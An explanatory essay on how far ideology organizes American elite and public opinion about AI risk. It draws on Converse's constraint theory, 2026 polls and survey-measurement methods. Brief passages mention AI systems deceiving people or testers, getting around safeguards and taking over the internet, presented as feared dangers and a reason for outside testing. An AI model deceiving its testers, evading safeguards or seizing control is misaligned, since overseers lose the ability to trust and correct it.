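# How far ideology organizes opinion on AI risk among elites and the public

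## What it means for ideology to organize opinion

In the study of public opinion, ideology means a set of political ideas connected closely enough that you can guess a person's position on one question from their position on another. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued that politicians and others who follow politics closely have opinions of this kind, and that most of the general public does not. AI risk is a new subject on which to test this claim. The first question is whether a group's opinions about AI fit together, and the second is whether the ordinary division between left and right, or between parties, is what connects them. These questions need separate answers because someone can have consistent views about AI that are unrelated to how they vote.

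In the autumn of 2026, Democrats and Republicans agreed on some questions about AI and differed on others. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought the technology was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. Those who said "too quickly" included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. This is cross-partisan agreement, in the sense that majorities of both parties' supporters gave the same answer, but the Republican majority is slim and the margin of error for one party's supporters is wider than the 2.9 points for the whole sample. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay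 and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both questions, but they differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of adults trusted neither.

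Leaders in the field were quarrelling in public. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had called earlier that month for slower development at the frontier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours on a single Saturday in which the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea. According to *保安全还是保速度* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Amodei had the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the former White House AI official David Sacks and the prize-winning computer scientist Yann LeCun all raised objections, and President Trump opposed any brake. LeCun recalled that he had laughed at Amodei in 2019 for thinking an early language model too dangerous to release, and suggested that everyone else should now laugh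 too. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some executives bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing ideologies rather than two sides, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists six groups, including separate populist camps.

"AI risk" covers a loose set of dangers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. Other people worry about how the data centers that run AI systems affect the places around them. AI ethics critics put bias, surveillance and exploitation first. Amodei wanted outside testers to examine models for dangers in cybersecurity and biology, and for a tendency to deceive people or get around safeguards. In the extreme case that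 吕 summarized from Amodei's essay, autonomous systems could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The most extreme danger is that humans lose control of AI altogether and humanity as a whole is harmed. These dangers differ in who would suffer, how soon, and how much technical knowledge a person needs to judge them. Fear of unemployment is not a logical reason to fear an engineered virus, so researchers have to measure whether people who worry about one of these dangers also worry about the rest.

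### Belief systems and constraint

The tools for measuring how far ideology organizes opinion go back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) began by setting aside the word "ideology", which he thought rival uses had muddled. He preferred "belief system", meaning a set of ideas and attitudes tied together so that holding one makes others likely. He called this tie constraint. For example, if an American of the 1950s opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, an observer could guess with better than even odds that the same person was a conservative who also opposed federal aid to schools and steeply progressive income taxes. The more accurate such guesses are across a population, the higher the constraint. Converse also described a dynamic form of constraint, in which changing one opinion makes a person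 change related ones. Measuring it requires different evidence, and most of his own figures concern the static form described above.

Centrality describes which belief a person keeps when two conflict. Converse imagined a voter who favors a policy, likes a party, and knows that the party supports the policy. If the party reverses its position and the voter can no longer deny the news, he can either like the party less or change his mind about the policy. Whichever attitude he changes was the less central. A Republican who admires Trump and wants AI development to slow down is in a similar position, provided she has heard where Trump stands. If she hasn't, there is little or no constraint between the two opinions.

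Range is the number of different subjects that a belief system covers. Converse's example of a narrow belief system was a set of beliefs about proper baptism rituals, which may be intricate but concern nothing else. At the other extreme was a doctrine linking control of the means of production to the social role of religion and a theory of art. Range distinguishes the two questions about AI. An engineer might hold tightly connected views on how soon powerful systems will arrive, how likely they are to escape control and which tests the law should require, yet nobody could necessarily infer her opinion on taxes or immigration from them. Her belief system would be constrained but narrow. Left-right ideology organizes opinion on AI only where belief systems are wide enough to cover both AI and the older disputes.

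Constraint is also different from agreement. The poll's 64 percent measures answers to one question, so it doesn't show whether the people who gave that answer also want licensing for AI companies, fear for their jobs, or think machines could escape control. The public can lean heavily one way on every question even if each person's answers have little to do with one another. When leaders split into hostile camps, their views can still be easy to predict, because within each camp a leader's opinion on one question predicts their opinions on the others. Polarization, the spread of opinion into opposed positions, often goes with high constraint, but neither requires the other.

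### Where constraint comes from

Logic ties some political opinions together, though less than one might suppose. Nobody can consistently want government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance at once. Yet Converse noted that Americans who favored larger welfare services tended to insist more on cutting taxes. People notice a contradiction only when they think about the conflicting ideas together. Converse cited an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out the connection. When the students answered again a week later, their replies were measurably more consistent, apparently just because they had thought about the propositions at roughly the same time. Since political leaders spend far more time than other people thinking about politics, Converse expected fewer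 plain inconsistencies among them.

A second source is psychological. Most broad belief systems rest on what Converse called "crowning postures", general premises about human nature or justice from which more specific opinions seem to follow. For social Darwinists, the premise was the survival of the fittest. Believers experience these connections as logical, but comparing movements suggests they are closer to habit. Converse's best illustration concerns technology. The Shakers, an American religious community, lived plainly, held property in common and withdrew from the world. Someone familiar with the Amish would expect the Shakers to shun machines too, but they prized labor-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. People can disapprove of worldliness with or without disapproving of technology, because neither view logically requires the other.

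Converse gave most weight to two social sources. The first is social position. People in the same position share interests and information, so they come to hold the same combination of views, and the arguments that connect these views may come afterwards. Such alliances shift over time. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural partner of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, who defended the link with equally good arguments.

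The other social source is how belief systems spread. Only a minuscule share of any population combines many separate ideas into a whole that large numbers of people find credible, which Converse calls "an act of creative synthesis". Everyone else receives the ideas in packages. They learn that if they believe one idea they will also believe another, and they come to see the package as natural. They may drop or add a minor item, but they agree with one another more than they would if each had worked out the implications alone. In Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015), a scholar who had written a book on ideology traced his whole research agenda to this passage.

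Knowledge of an ideology comes at two levels, knowing which positions go together and knowing why. Converse expected a very large majority of Americans in his day to have absorbed the notion that Communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. The first kind of knowledge is simple and spreads easily, while the second requires a good deal of background. The difference matters most when a new question comes up. Someone who understands why two positions belong together can often work out what a consistent conservative or socialist ought to think about a third, while someone who knows only that they go together has to wait to be told. One of Converse's respondents called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man and he was a working man. These beliefs were tightly connected but extended to little else, and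 when asked whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he felt strongly that it should.

*The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, by Freeder, Lenz and Turney, returns to the simpler of the two levels to re-examine why people's answers to policy questions change so much from one survey to the next. The Berkeley dissertation *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, which includes that paper, reports a strong relationship between knowing the parties' positions and holding stable opinions.

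### Congressional candidates and voters in 1958

Converse's central evidence came from two 1958 surveys, one of candidates for Congress and one of a cross-section of the national electorate. Both covered four domestic issues (employment, aid to education, federal housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing), three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments, and isolationism), and party preference. He calculated a coefficient of association for every pair of these items, then averaged the coefficients by type of pair.

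| Pairs of opinions | Congressional candidates | Electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| Two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| An issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

The coefficient is one that the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed, now usually called gamma. It runs from zero, where one answer is no help in predicting another, to one in either direction, where prediction is perfect. To see what a value means, draw two people at random who differ from each other on both questions, say on jobs and on school aid. With no association, the one who is keener on federal job programs will also be keener on federal school aid half the time. At .53 this happens in about 77 draws out of 100, at .23 in about 62, and at .11 in about 56, which is not much of an improvement on tossing a coin. (Some pairs run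 in the opposite direction; Converse averaged the sizes and disregarded the signs.)

Read this way, the candidates were far from perfectly predictable. Their opinions were still much more closely linked than voters' opinions, and across a wider range of issues. The coefficient between candidates' domestic and foreign policy opinions was .25, slightly higher than the one between voters' opinions on two domestic issues. Candidates' party preference was also related to their positions on issues, with coefficients reaching .68 for both employment and housing. Among voters, party preference was largely separate from issue positions, which Converse described as almost "a belief system of its own".

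The averages leave out whether each correlation was positive or negative, which also matters. Candidates who favored federal aid to schools were likely to favor American involvement abroad, a combination that newspaper readers of the 1950s would have called liberal. Voters who favored school aid leaned slightly toward isolationism. Someone predicting voters' opinions on these two issues would therefore have done better to assume no connection than to assume that voters combined them as candidates did.

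Converse conceded that an average of such coefficients has little statistical meaning and offered his as a rough summary. The two groups also answered differently worded questions. On employment, voters responded to a statement that the government ought to see to it that everybody who wants work can find a job, while candidates chose between federal programs and leaving the matter to private industry or to state and local government. Stating the alternative probably made it easier to answer along ideological lines, and others have since strongly criticized the question wording and measurement error. But his other evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1956 interviews, only about 2.5 percent of the sample actively judged politics by a broad standard such as liberal and conservative, and another 9 percent came close. When researchers asked the same people typical policy questions at intervals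 of about two years, about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. More recently, Coppock and Green (2022) cited a range of only about 20 to 40 percent for the share of the American public whose opinions are constrained in the static sense.

Converse thought that ordinary citizens could have real opinions, but that the electorate divides into many "issue publics", each made up of people who care about one subject and may be indifferent to the next. He also found an exception to his rule that voters' opinions are less tightly connected than those of candidates. Voters' answers about school desegregation and about fair treatment in jobs and housing had a coefficient of .57, higher than for any of the pairs that went into the averages above, while a roughly similar pair of questions gave only .31 among the candidates. He thought this was because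 both questions concerned the fortunes of Black Americans, a group that everyone could recognize. Many voters could answer both from their feelings about that group, whereas some candidates were thinking about the proper limits of federal aid. The public's opinions can therefore be more tightly connected than those of its leaders on matters that plainly help or hurt a visible group.

### Three kinds of elite

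Converse used congressional candidates because he had data on them, and he expected the same contrast from newspaper editors, political writers, or clergy compared with their congregations. The choice of elite matters more for AI. Three groups have unusual influence over the subject. Tech leaders run or finance the companies that build AI systems and the chips those systems run on. AI researchers do the scientific work, both in those companies and in universities. Policymakers are the legislators and officials who write and carry out the rules. Some people belong to more than one group, such as Hassabis, a scientist who runs a laboratory.

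There is good reason to expect these groups to differ from one another as well as from the public, partly because their interests differ. 吕 observed that the leading laboratories directly face the consequences if a model goes wrong, so they have more reason to stress safety, while chip companies, investors and policymakers focus more on computing investment, growth and American technological leadership. Critics suspected that the laboratories had another motive for calling for common standards. Strict requirements are easier to meet for firms that already have vast computing power and legal staff than for start-ups, universities or open-source developers, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are an example of Converse's first social source, and position in the industry may predict a person's views on regulation better than party does. But it is an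 imperfect guide, since Zuckerberg sided with the skeptics even though Meta trains large models of its own.

The groups also differ in what they know. Converse pointed out that a person's knowledge depends on specialized interests as well as education. A legislator may understand party conflict in detail but have only a hazy idea of how engineers train a model, and for many researchers the reverse will be true. Legislators also win office under party labels and work in party caucuses, and Converse found the strong links between party and policy among would-be legislators. Researchers face no comparable partisan pressure in the laboratory. One would therefore expect policymakers to fit AI into the belief system they already have, and researchers to build a narrower one around AI itself, with tech leaders somewhere between, depending on how much business they have with government. Averaging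 all three groups as "the elite" would hide these differences.

### What the theory implies for AI

In a long note to his essay, Converse described what usually happens when a new issue has no obvious place on the left-right scale. Leaders already known as liberal or conservative on other grounds find some limited aspect of the issue that they can connect to their side, and begin to drift toward one position. Their opponents drift toward the other, either because of that aspect or simply because parties compete. The alignment later comes to seem logical. His example was British entry into the European Common Market, which Conservatives came to favor and Labour to oppose, although observers had often predicted the reverse when the question was new. If an issue never fits the scale but becomes important enough, it can instead split the existing parties and redraw the lines between them.

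Leaders can connect AI to many established issues in American politics, including business regulation, rivalry with China, the environment, jobs and the power of large companies. These issues do not all favor the same position on AI. A conservative could defend AI companies against regulators or defend workers and towns against AI companies. Converse's account does not predict which position will win, but it does imply a good deal about the order in which things should happen.

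Among people who follow AI closely, opinions on different AI questions should already predict one another, because these people connect the questions to one another and talk mostly to others who do the same. These patterns of opinion may owe little to party. Among everyone else, constraint should be weak. Knowing that someone thinks AI is moving too fast should help only modestly in guessing her views on chip export controls or outside testing of models. Opinions should also be more stable on matters that affect people directly. In Converse's repeated interviews, answers about jobs were considerably more stable than answers about foreign aid, so views on unemployment or a local data center should be more stable than views on rules for frontier laboratories. The exception for visible groups should also apply to AI. Questions that set workers against technology billionaires may draw quite consistent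 answers from people who have no theory of AI, and this gives AI populists, who oppose the power of AI companies over jobs, communities and politics, an advantage over anyone whose case depends on technical argument.

Partisan sorting is the degree to which an opinion follows party or left-right position. It should appear late among the public, because most citizens cannot deduce a Democratic or Republican position on AI themselves. They need a cue, a signal from a party or leader about which position is theirs. The cue also has to reach them, a process that the political scientist John Zaller later modeled in detail. How fast a cue spreads depends partly on its content. In 1960 the news that the Democratic presidential candidate was Catholic reached nearly everyone and affected the behavior of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. More complicated messages spread poorly, however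 loudly leaders repeat them. Around the time of the televised hearings that marked the climax of Senator Joseph McCarthy's anticommunist campaign, 30 percent of a national sample could not name any member of Congress who was investigating communism at home. Most people may likewise not notice a furious argument among AI executives.

The September poll cannot show whether any of this is happening. Its 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could mean that some Republicans had heard Trump reject a slowdown and followed him, or it could reflect older differences over business and regulation that did not depend on any leader. The 54 percent of Republicans who disagreed with Trump may have rejected his position or never heard it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to ask the same people about several AI issues, repeat the questions over time, and record what respondents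 know of the parties' positions. Such surveys would weaken Converse's account if they showed that ordinary citizens' views on AI were as tightly connected as those of legislators or researchers, on questions that name no familiar group. They would also weaken it if they showed that the public had divided by party before party leaders took sides, or that researchers and executives who regularly debate AI held views on one AI question that did not predict their views on others.

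## How constraint is measured

Researchers usually measure constraint by correlating people's answers to different questions. These correlations are easy to misread, partly because commentators use "polarized", "partisan" and "ideological" interchangeably. Agreement, polarization, partisan sorting and constraint are separate properties of a group's opinions.

A group can have any one of these without the others. Imagine four Democrats and four Republicans who are asked whether the government should license powerful AI models and whether it should limit new data centers. They answer each question on a scale from −2 (strongly opposed) to +2 (strongly in favor). The table gives four versions of this group and lists each party's members in the same order for both questions.

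| Version of the group | Democrats: licensing | Democrats: data centers | Republicans: licensing | Republicans: data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Polarization only | +2, +2, −2, −2 | +2, −2, +2, −2 | +2, +2, −2, −2 | +2, −2, +2, −2 |
| Sorting only | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
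| Constraint only | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

When all eight people mildly favor both policies, their answers don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. In the polarized version, everyone feels strongly, but each party is evenly divided, and a person's view of licensing doesn't predict her view of data centers. In the sorted version, party predicts a person's view of licensing, though nobody feels strongly and views on data centers are unrelated to party or to views on licensing. In the constrained version, anyone who favors licensing also favors limits on data centers, regardless of party.

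Real electorates mix these properties, but the properties can still change separately. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, pointed out that researchers commonly measure polarization by the variation in answers to a single question, and that by this measure Americans had become no more polarized in two or three decades. In the published version, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) used national election surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that opinions had become substantially more correlated with party but hardly more correlated with one another. Both can be true because correlations with party produce only weak correlations between opinions. If party correlates at .3 with each of two opinions, and nothing else connects them, the two opinions will correlate at only .3 × .3, or .09.

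Mason (2015) similarly separated hostility from disagreement, arguing that sorting had increased social polarization more than it had made people's positions extreme. Partisans who are angry at each other may therefore want much the same AI policy. More recent research suggests that constraint has been rising too. *A broken egg of US political beliefs* describes opinions on five political issues changing from a largely unstructured pattern in 2000 to a single left-right dimension in 2020. Two other researchers, interviewed by Grossmann, who hosts a political science podcast for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, also find the public more ideologically consistent than it used to be.

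### The same poll in three measures

An October 2026 poll shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out independents, assumes 100 supporters of each party, and counts every other answer, including "don't know", as a no. Strictly, the example measures sorting because it relates an opinion to party, but the same calculation works for two opinions.

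Gamma, the coefficient Converse used, and phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no questions, both use the difference between two products. The first product is the number of Democrats who said yes times the number of Republicans who said no (74 × 39 = 2,886). The second is the number of Republicans who said yes times the number of Democrats who said no (61 × 26 = 1,586). The products would be equal if party made no difference, but here they differ by 1,300. Gamma divides this difference by the sum of the products, 4,472, which gives .29. Phi divides it by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals (100, 100, 135 and 65), about 9,370, which gives .14.

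Gamma is larger because it is calculated only from pairs of people who differ in both party and answer. In about 65 of every 100 such pairs, the Democrat wants more regulation. Phi also reflects the Democrats and Republicans who gave the same answer, so it stays close to the 13-point gap between the parties.

If you don't know a person's party, your best guess is that she said yes, because 135 of the 200 people did, and you will be right 67.5 percent of the time. If you learn that she is a Republican, your best guess is still yes, because most Republicans also said yes. Knowing party changes your confidence but not your guesses, so across all 200 people you are still right 67.5 percent of the time.

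Compare an invented legislature in which 95 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans vote for an AI bill.

| | Poll (74% and 61%) | Invented legislature (95% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | .14 | .85 |
| Gamma | .29 | .99 |
| Correct guesses without knowing party | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses knowing party | 67.5% | 92.5% |

Knowing the legislators' parties improves your guesses about their positions from little better than chance to nearly always right. There is a party gap in both cases, but only in the legislature can you use party to reliably predict which side a particular person is on.

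### How a low correlation can hide structure

When most people agree on one question but divide on another, the correlation between their answers can't be very high. Suppose that 90 percent of a thousand people want humans to keep control of AI, that 50 percent want limits on data centers, and that everyone who wants the limits also wants human control. Then 500 people want both, 400 want only human control, 100 want neither, and nobody wants only the limits. Yet phi, the correlation between two yes-or-no answers, is only .33. It can't go higher, because with these totals at least 400 people must say yes to human control and no to the limits. In general, the ceiling is the square root of [*q*(1 − *p*)] / [*p*(1 − *q*)], where *p* is the larger share of support and *q* the smaller.

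Gamma has the opposite weakness. In this example it equals 1, its maximum, because one of the four combinations is empty. If ten of the hundred people who reject human control wanted the limits, with the totals unchanged, gamma would fall to .83, so ten people in a thousand can change it a good deal. *Consensual Attitudes and Attitude Structure* used questions about race from a 1968 survey to demonstrate the general problem. Researchers tended to leave out questions on which nearly everyone agreed as uninteresting. When they included such questions, most measures of association misrepresented how consistent people were.

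Broad support for controls on AI does not prove that the public's opinions are incoherent, even if those opinions correlate weakly. It does not prove that they are coherent either, because if two policies each have 90 percent support and people's opinions on them are unrelated, 81 percent will favor both by chance.

Correlations can also cancel out when groups are pooled. Suppose half the public sees strict rules for AI companies and strict limits on chip exports as two ways of restraining a dangerous technology, while the other half sees export limits as a favor to the companies and supports one policy or the other. A researcher who pooled the two halves could find no correlation, although everyone had a settled way of connecting the issues. Veerman (1981), in *Belief Publics or Elites?*, found signs of this among 1,302 Danes interviewed in 1971. He divided 128 people with extreme views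 on both economic liberalism and trust in politicians by how they combined the two. Several other correlations that looked negligible among the 128 were sizable within each subgroup but ran in opposite directions. One subgroup had only 43 members, so this is better evidence that correlations can cancel out than of how often they do.

*Beyond constraint* (Bertero, 2025) distinguishes how strongly people's opinions are connected from how far people agree about which opinions belong together. A survey taken after Italy's 2022 election revealed three types of belief system, and people's vote and left-right position predicted their type better than any other characteristic. Bertero expects less disagreement about which opinions belong together where two parties oppose each other on every issue, because if one party supports two policies and the other rejects both, the policies correlate positively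 among both parties' voters. This applies less to AI in the United States as long as neither party has a settled set of positions. *Measuring Belief System Structure* (Barton and Parsons, 1977) offered a way to handle disagreement of this kind, a measure of consistency that researchers calculate for each individual before comparing elites with other people.

Converse conceded that correlations across a group could never settle how any individual's beliefs were organized, and that less informed people might connect ideas in their own unusual ways. But he argued that if these personal systems meant something to them, they should give much the same answers two years later, and many did not. His case against the public therefore rested on the instability of its answers, and critics challenged that part of his argument.

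### Vague questions or vague opinions

Any randomness in people's answers lowers the correlations between them. If half the variation in the answers to each of two questions is noise, a true correlation of .60 will show up as .30. Researchers disagree about where the noise comes from. Converse thought that much of it came from people who had no opinion and picked an answer to be polite or to hide their ignorance. He tested the idea on people interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, as Smith (1981) explains in *Nonattitudes*. Answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse therefore divided people into those who never changed and those who answered at random. On this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so the switchers' 1958 answers should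 not predict their 1960 answers. The model fitted one question, on government's role in power and housing, almost perfectly and came close on the others.

Christopher Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) analyzed the same interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Achen estimated how much of the variation came from vague questions and answer categories. Once he allowed for this, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared, and he blamed the questions rather than the respondents. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the economy, so that random errors would tend to cancel. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and the three researchers concluded that most of the public does hold real opinions.

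Freeder and colleagues replied that averaging reduces every kind of noise, whether it comes from ambiguous questions, mixed feelings, or not knowing which positions go together. To tell these sources apart, they used surveys that had asked people to place both themselves and the presidential candidates or parties on the same issue scales. They counted a person as knowing "what goes with what" on an issue if she placed the more liberal side to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews.

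The main example covers four economic questions that the same Americans answered in 1972 and 1976. Averaging the four answers instead of using a single one raised the correlation between the two years from .43 to .61, much as the measurement-error account would predict. General political knowledge made little difference, with correlations of .57 in the least informed fifth and .67 in the best informed. Knowing the candidates' positions mattered far more. Even with averaging, the correlation was .36 among the 35 percent of respondents who placed the candidates correctly on none of the four issues, compared with .88 among the 8 percent who did so on all four. Other American and British surveys gave similar results.

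Averaging answers barely helped the people who could not place the candidates, so bad questions were not the whole problem. Freeder and colleagues also compared each person's opinions across issues. People held steadier opinions on the issues where they knew the parties' positions, so age or careful answering in general cannot explain the result. But on most issues, people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it also had unstable opinions. The exceptions included abortion, marijuana and school busing, which people can judge without much technical knowledge.

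The 20 to 40 percent that Coppock and Green cited as a figure for static constraint comes from this work, but strictly it measures the share of people whose opinion on a given issue is stable. Freeder and colleagues first estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans had moderately stable opinions. They then lowered the range because only 70 to 80 percent of those who know the parties' positions on an issue also agree with their own party.

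This reply weakens Achen's position considerably, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining noise comes from the questions. Questions are also vaguest to the people who know least about the subject, so it may be hard to tell whether their answers vary because of bad wording or weak opinions. The reply is harder to apply to AI because Freeder and colleagues chose periods when the parties' positions were distinct, prominent and fairly constant. Few people can have learned positions that are still forming, so opinions on AI are likely to be unstable. Averaging a dozen AI questions will make those opinions look more stable whatever the cause of the instability.

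Anyone who compares AI polls from different years risks mistaking a change in the questions for a change in constraint. American voters' opinions seemed to become much more tightly connected between 1956 and 1972, and many researchers credited the ideological presidential election of 1964. *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public* argued that there had probably been little change, and that most of the apparent rise came from new survey questions.

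### Changing one opinion to see whether others follow

Even a perfectly measured correlation between two opinions doesn't show whether changing one would change the other. Testing for this effect, called dynamic constraint, requires an experiment. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2020 manuscript; article published in 2022), Coppock and Green changed people's opinions on one subject and checked whether their opinions on others also changed. This method is better at ruling out dynamic constraint than confirming it. If only the targeted opinion changes, the change cannot have spread through a wider belief system, but if other opinions change too, the information may have affected each one separately.

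In the largest experiment, participants read one of four newspaper opinion pieces, or none. Each piece took a libertarian position on transport funding, a flat income tax, veterans' health care, or Wall Street regulation. Everyone then answered sixteen questions, four on each subject. All four pieces complained of government waste or interference, so a reader persuaded that the federal government wastes money on trains had some reason to doubt that it should run hospitals for veterans.

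Coppock and Green ran the experiment on 3,001 ordinary Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 2,524 from the survey supplier Lucid. They also recruited 2,181 people they called elites, who were congressional staffers, journalists, political professionals and financial workers rather than tech leaders, AI researchers or legislators. About 97 percent of this group read the news at least daily, and 71 percent had a graduate degree.

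| | "Elite" sample | Mechanical Turk | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, questions on the same subject | .39 | .30 | .12 |
| Average correlation, questions on different subjects | .22 | .06 | .00 |
| Effect of an article on its own subject | .22 | .42 | .25 |
| Effect of an article on the other subjects | .01 | .004 | −.02 |

The effects are in standard deviations, so .42 is a substantial change for one short article. The top half of the table repeats Converse's finding that politically engaged people have more closely connected opinions. The bottom half is the surprising part. The articles persuaded all three samples on the subjects they covered but did not change any sample's opinions on other subjects. Of 144 estimated effects on other subjects, nine were statistically significant, about seven would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for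 the number of tests. Interviews ten days and a month later showed no delayed change.

In the pooled samples, the effect on other subjects was 1.4 percent of the direct effect. The estimate for the elite sample is much less precise, with a margin of uncertainty from about −26 to +26 percent, so the experiment rules out a large spillover among these insiders but not a modest one.

Coppock and Green then tried more closely related subjects, in case the first four were too far apart. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For some, the question specified employers with "deeply held religious convictions", and that wording raised agreement by .44 points on a seven-point scale. It did not raise support for excusing officials who objected to issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples, or for prayer in public schools. When Coppock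 and Green repeated the experiment with nearly 3,000 people, the only significant shift on a related question was small and in the opposite direction from the one expected.

They also repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who had redrawn a graph so that the rise in American income inequality looked either slight or dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had grown was about 25 percentage points higher with the dramatic version, but the graph had no clear effect on whether people thought the economic system was fair. This result partly answers the objection that the people easiest to persuade may be those whose opinions are least connected, because so many people changed their minds that they cannot be just a small, unusual group.

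A change in one opinion does sometimes spread to others. In a 2016 study that Coppock and Green cite as an exception, doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's views on gay rights. Work by the psychologist Mark Brandt, which Grossmann discusses in *How we connect our political beliefs*, may help explain such cases. Brandt found that the connections people see between their own beliefs need not match the correlations in society, and that the personal connections better predict where a change will spread. Researchers may have looked for spillovers between opinions that are correlated in society but that the people they studied didn't connect.

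If changing one opinion leaves the others alone, something else presumably makes politically engaged people's opinions so consistent. Coppock and Green suspect social pressure. They found survey respondents who wanted a smaller government with fewer services but more spending on education, or a larger government with more services but less spending on education. They pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them, then asked everyone about five other kinds of spending, from pensions to foreign aid. Among supporters of small government, those told about the contradiction wanted less spending on the other items than those who weren't, by .17 and .15 points in two samples, on a scale from −1 to +1. There were too few inconsistent supporters of large government to give a clear result.

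Party leaders, interest groups and commentators constantly chide politicians in this way. The explanation is plausible, but Coppock and Green tested the effect of chiding on samples of the public, so its role in forming elite opinion remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that a staffer who became convinced that AI systems deceive their testers might not reconsider her view of chip exports until a colleague asked how the two views fitted together.

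### Polls for the public, public records for elites

The chiding result points to the main hazard in comparing elites with the public on AI, which is that the two groups' opinions are measured differently. Pollsters ask ordinary people unexpected questions, which they answer in a few seconds and with no consequences if they contradict themselves. Researchers mostly study tech leaders and policymakers through their speeches, essays, votes and campaign spending. AI researchers do fill in surveys, but rarely the same ones as the public.

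People produce these public records under pressures that make their opinions look more consistent. An executive who writes an essay on AI chooses its subjects, can leave out whatever she is unsure about, and has colleagues who can catch contradictions before publication. Executives with no settled view tend not to write essays. A legislator votes on bills that party leaders have selected, often because the bills unite their own side, and must accept or reject each bill whole, with no "don't know" option. A donation to a political group supports everything the group stands for, even if the donor cares about one item and dislikes another. Public records sometimes make a person look less consistent than she is, as when an executive tells regulators one thing and investors another, but more often they will hide doubts and mixed feelings that a private questionnaire would have picked up. Noise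 in the polls also lowers the correlations for the public, so both errors can make the gap between elites and the public look wider than it is.

Converse had no repeated interviews with politicians, so he used congressional roll calls to estimate that about eighteen in twenty members would take the same side of an issue two years later, compared with thirteen in twenty voters. Smith notes that this part of the argument was weak. A gap remains when researchers ask both groups the same questions. Veerman cites a Dutch study from the early 1970s in which the average correlation among seven questions was .49 for members of parliament and .12 for the public. But the insiders in Coppock and Green's survey, who answered the same sixteen questions as everyone else, had no party whip or audience to satisfy. Their opinions on different subjects correlated at only .22.

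## What polls of the public show

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. Majorities of both parties' supporters said so in several national polls from the autumn of 2026. Agreement was widest on general statements about safety and narrower on questions that mentioned data centers, President Trump or competition with China.

### Fear, pace and regulation

Many Americans now think AI could cause a catastrophe. In a September survey for Politico, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (quoted in Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). When Quinnipiac University asked adults later that month how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*,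 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 62 percent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future (reported by Taiwan's 商傳媒, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026).

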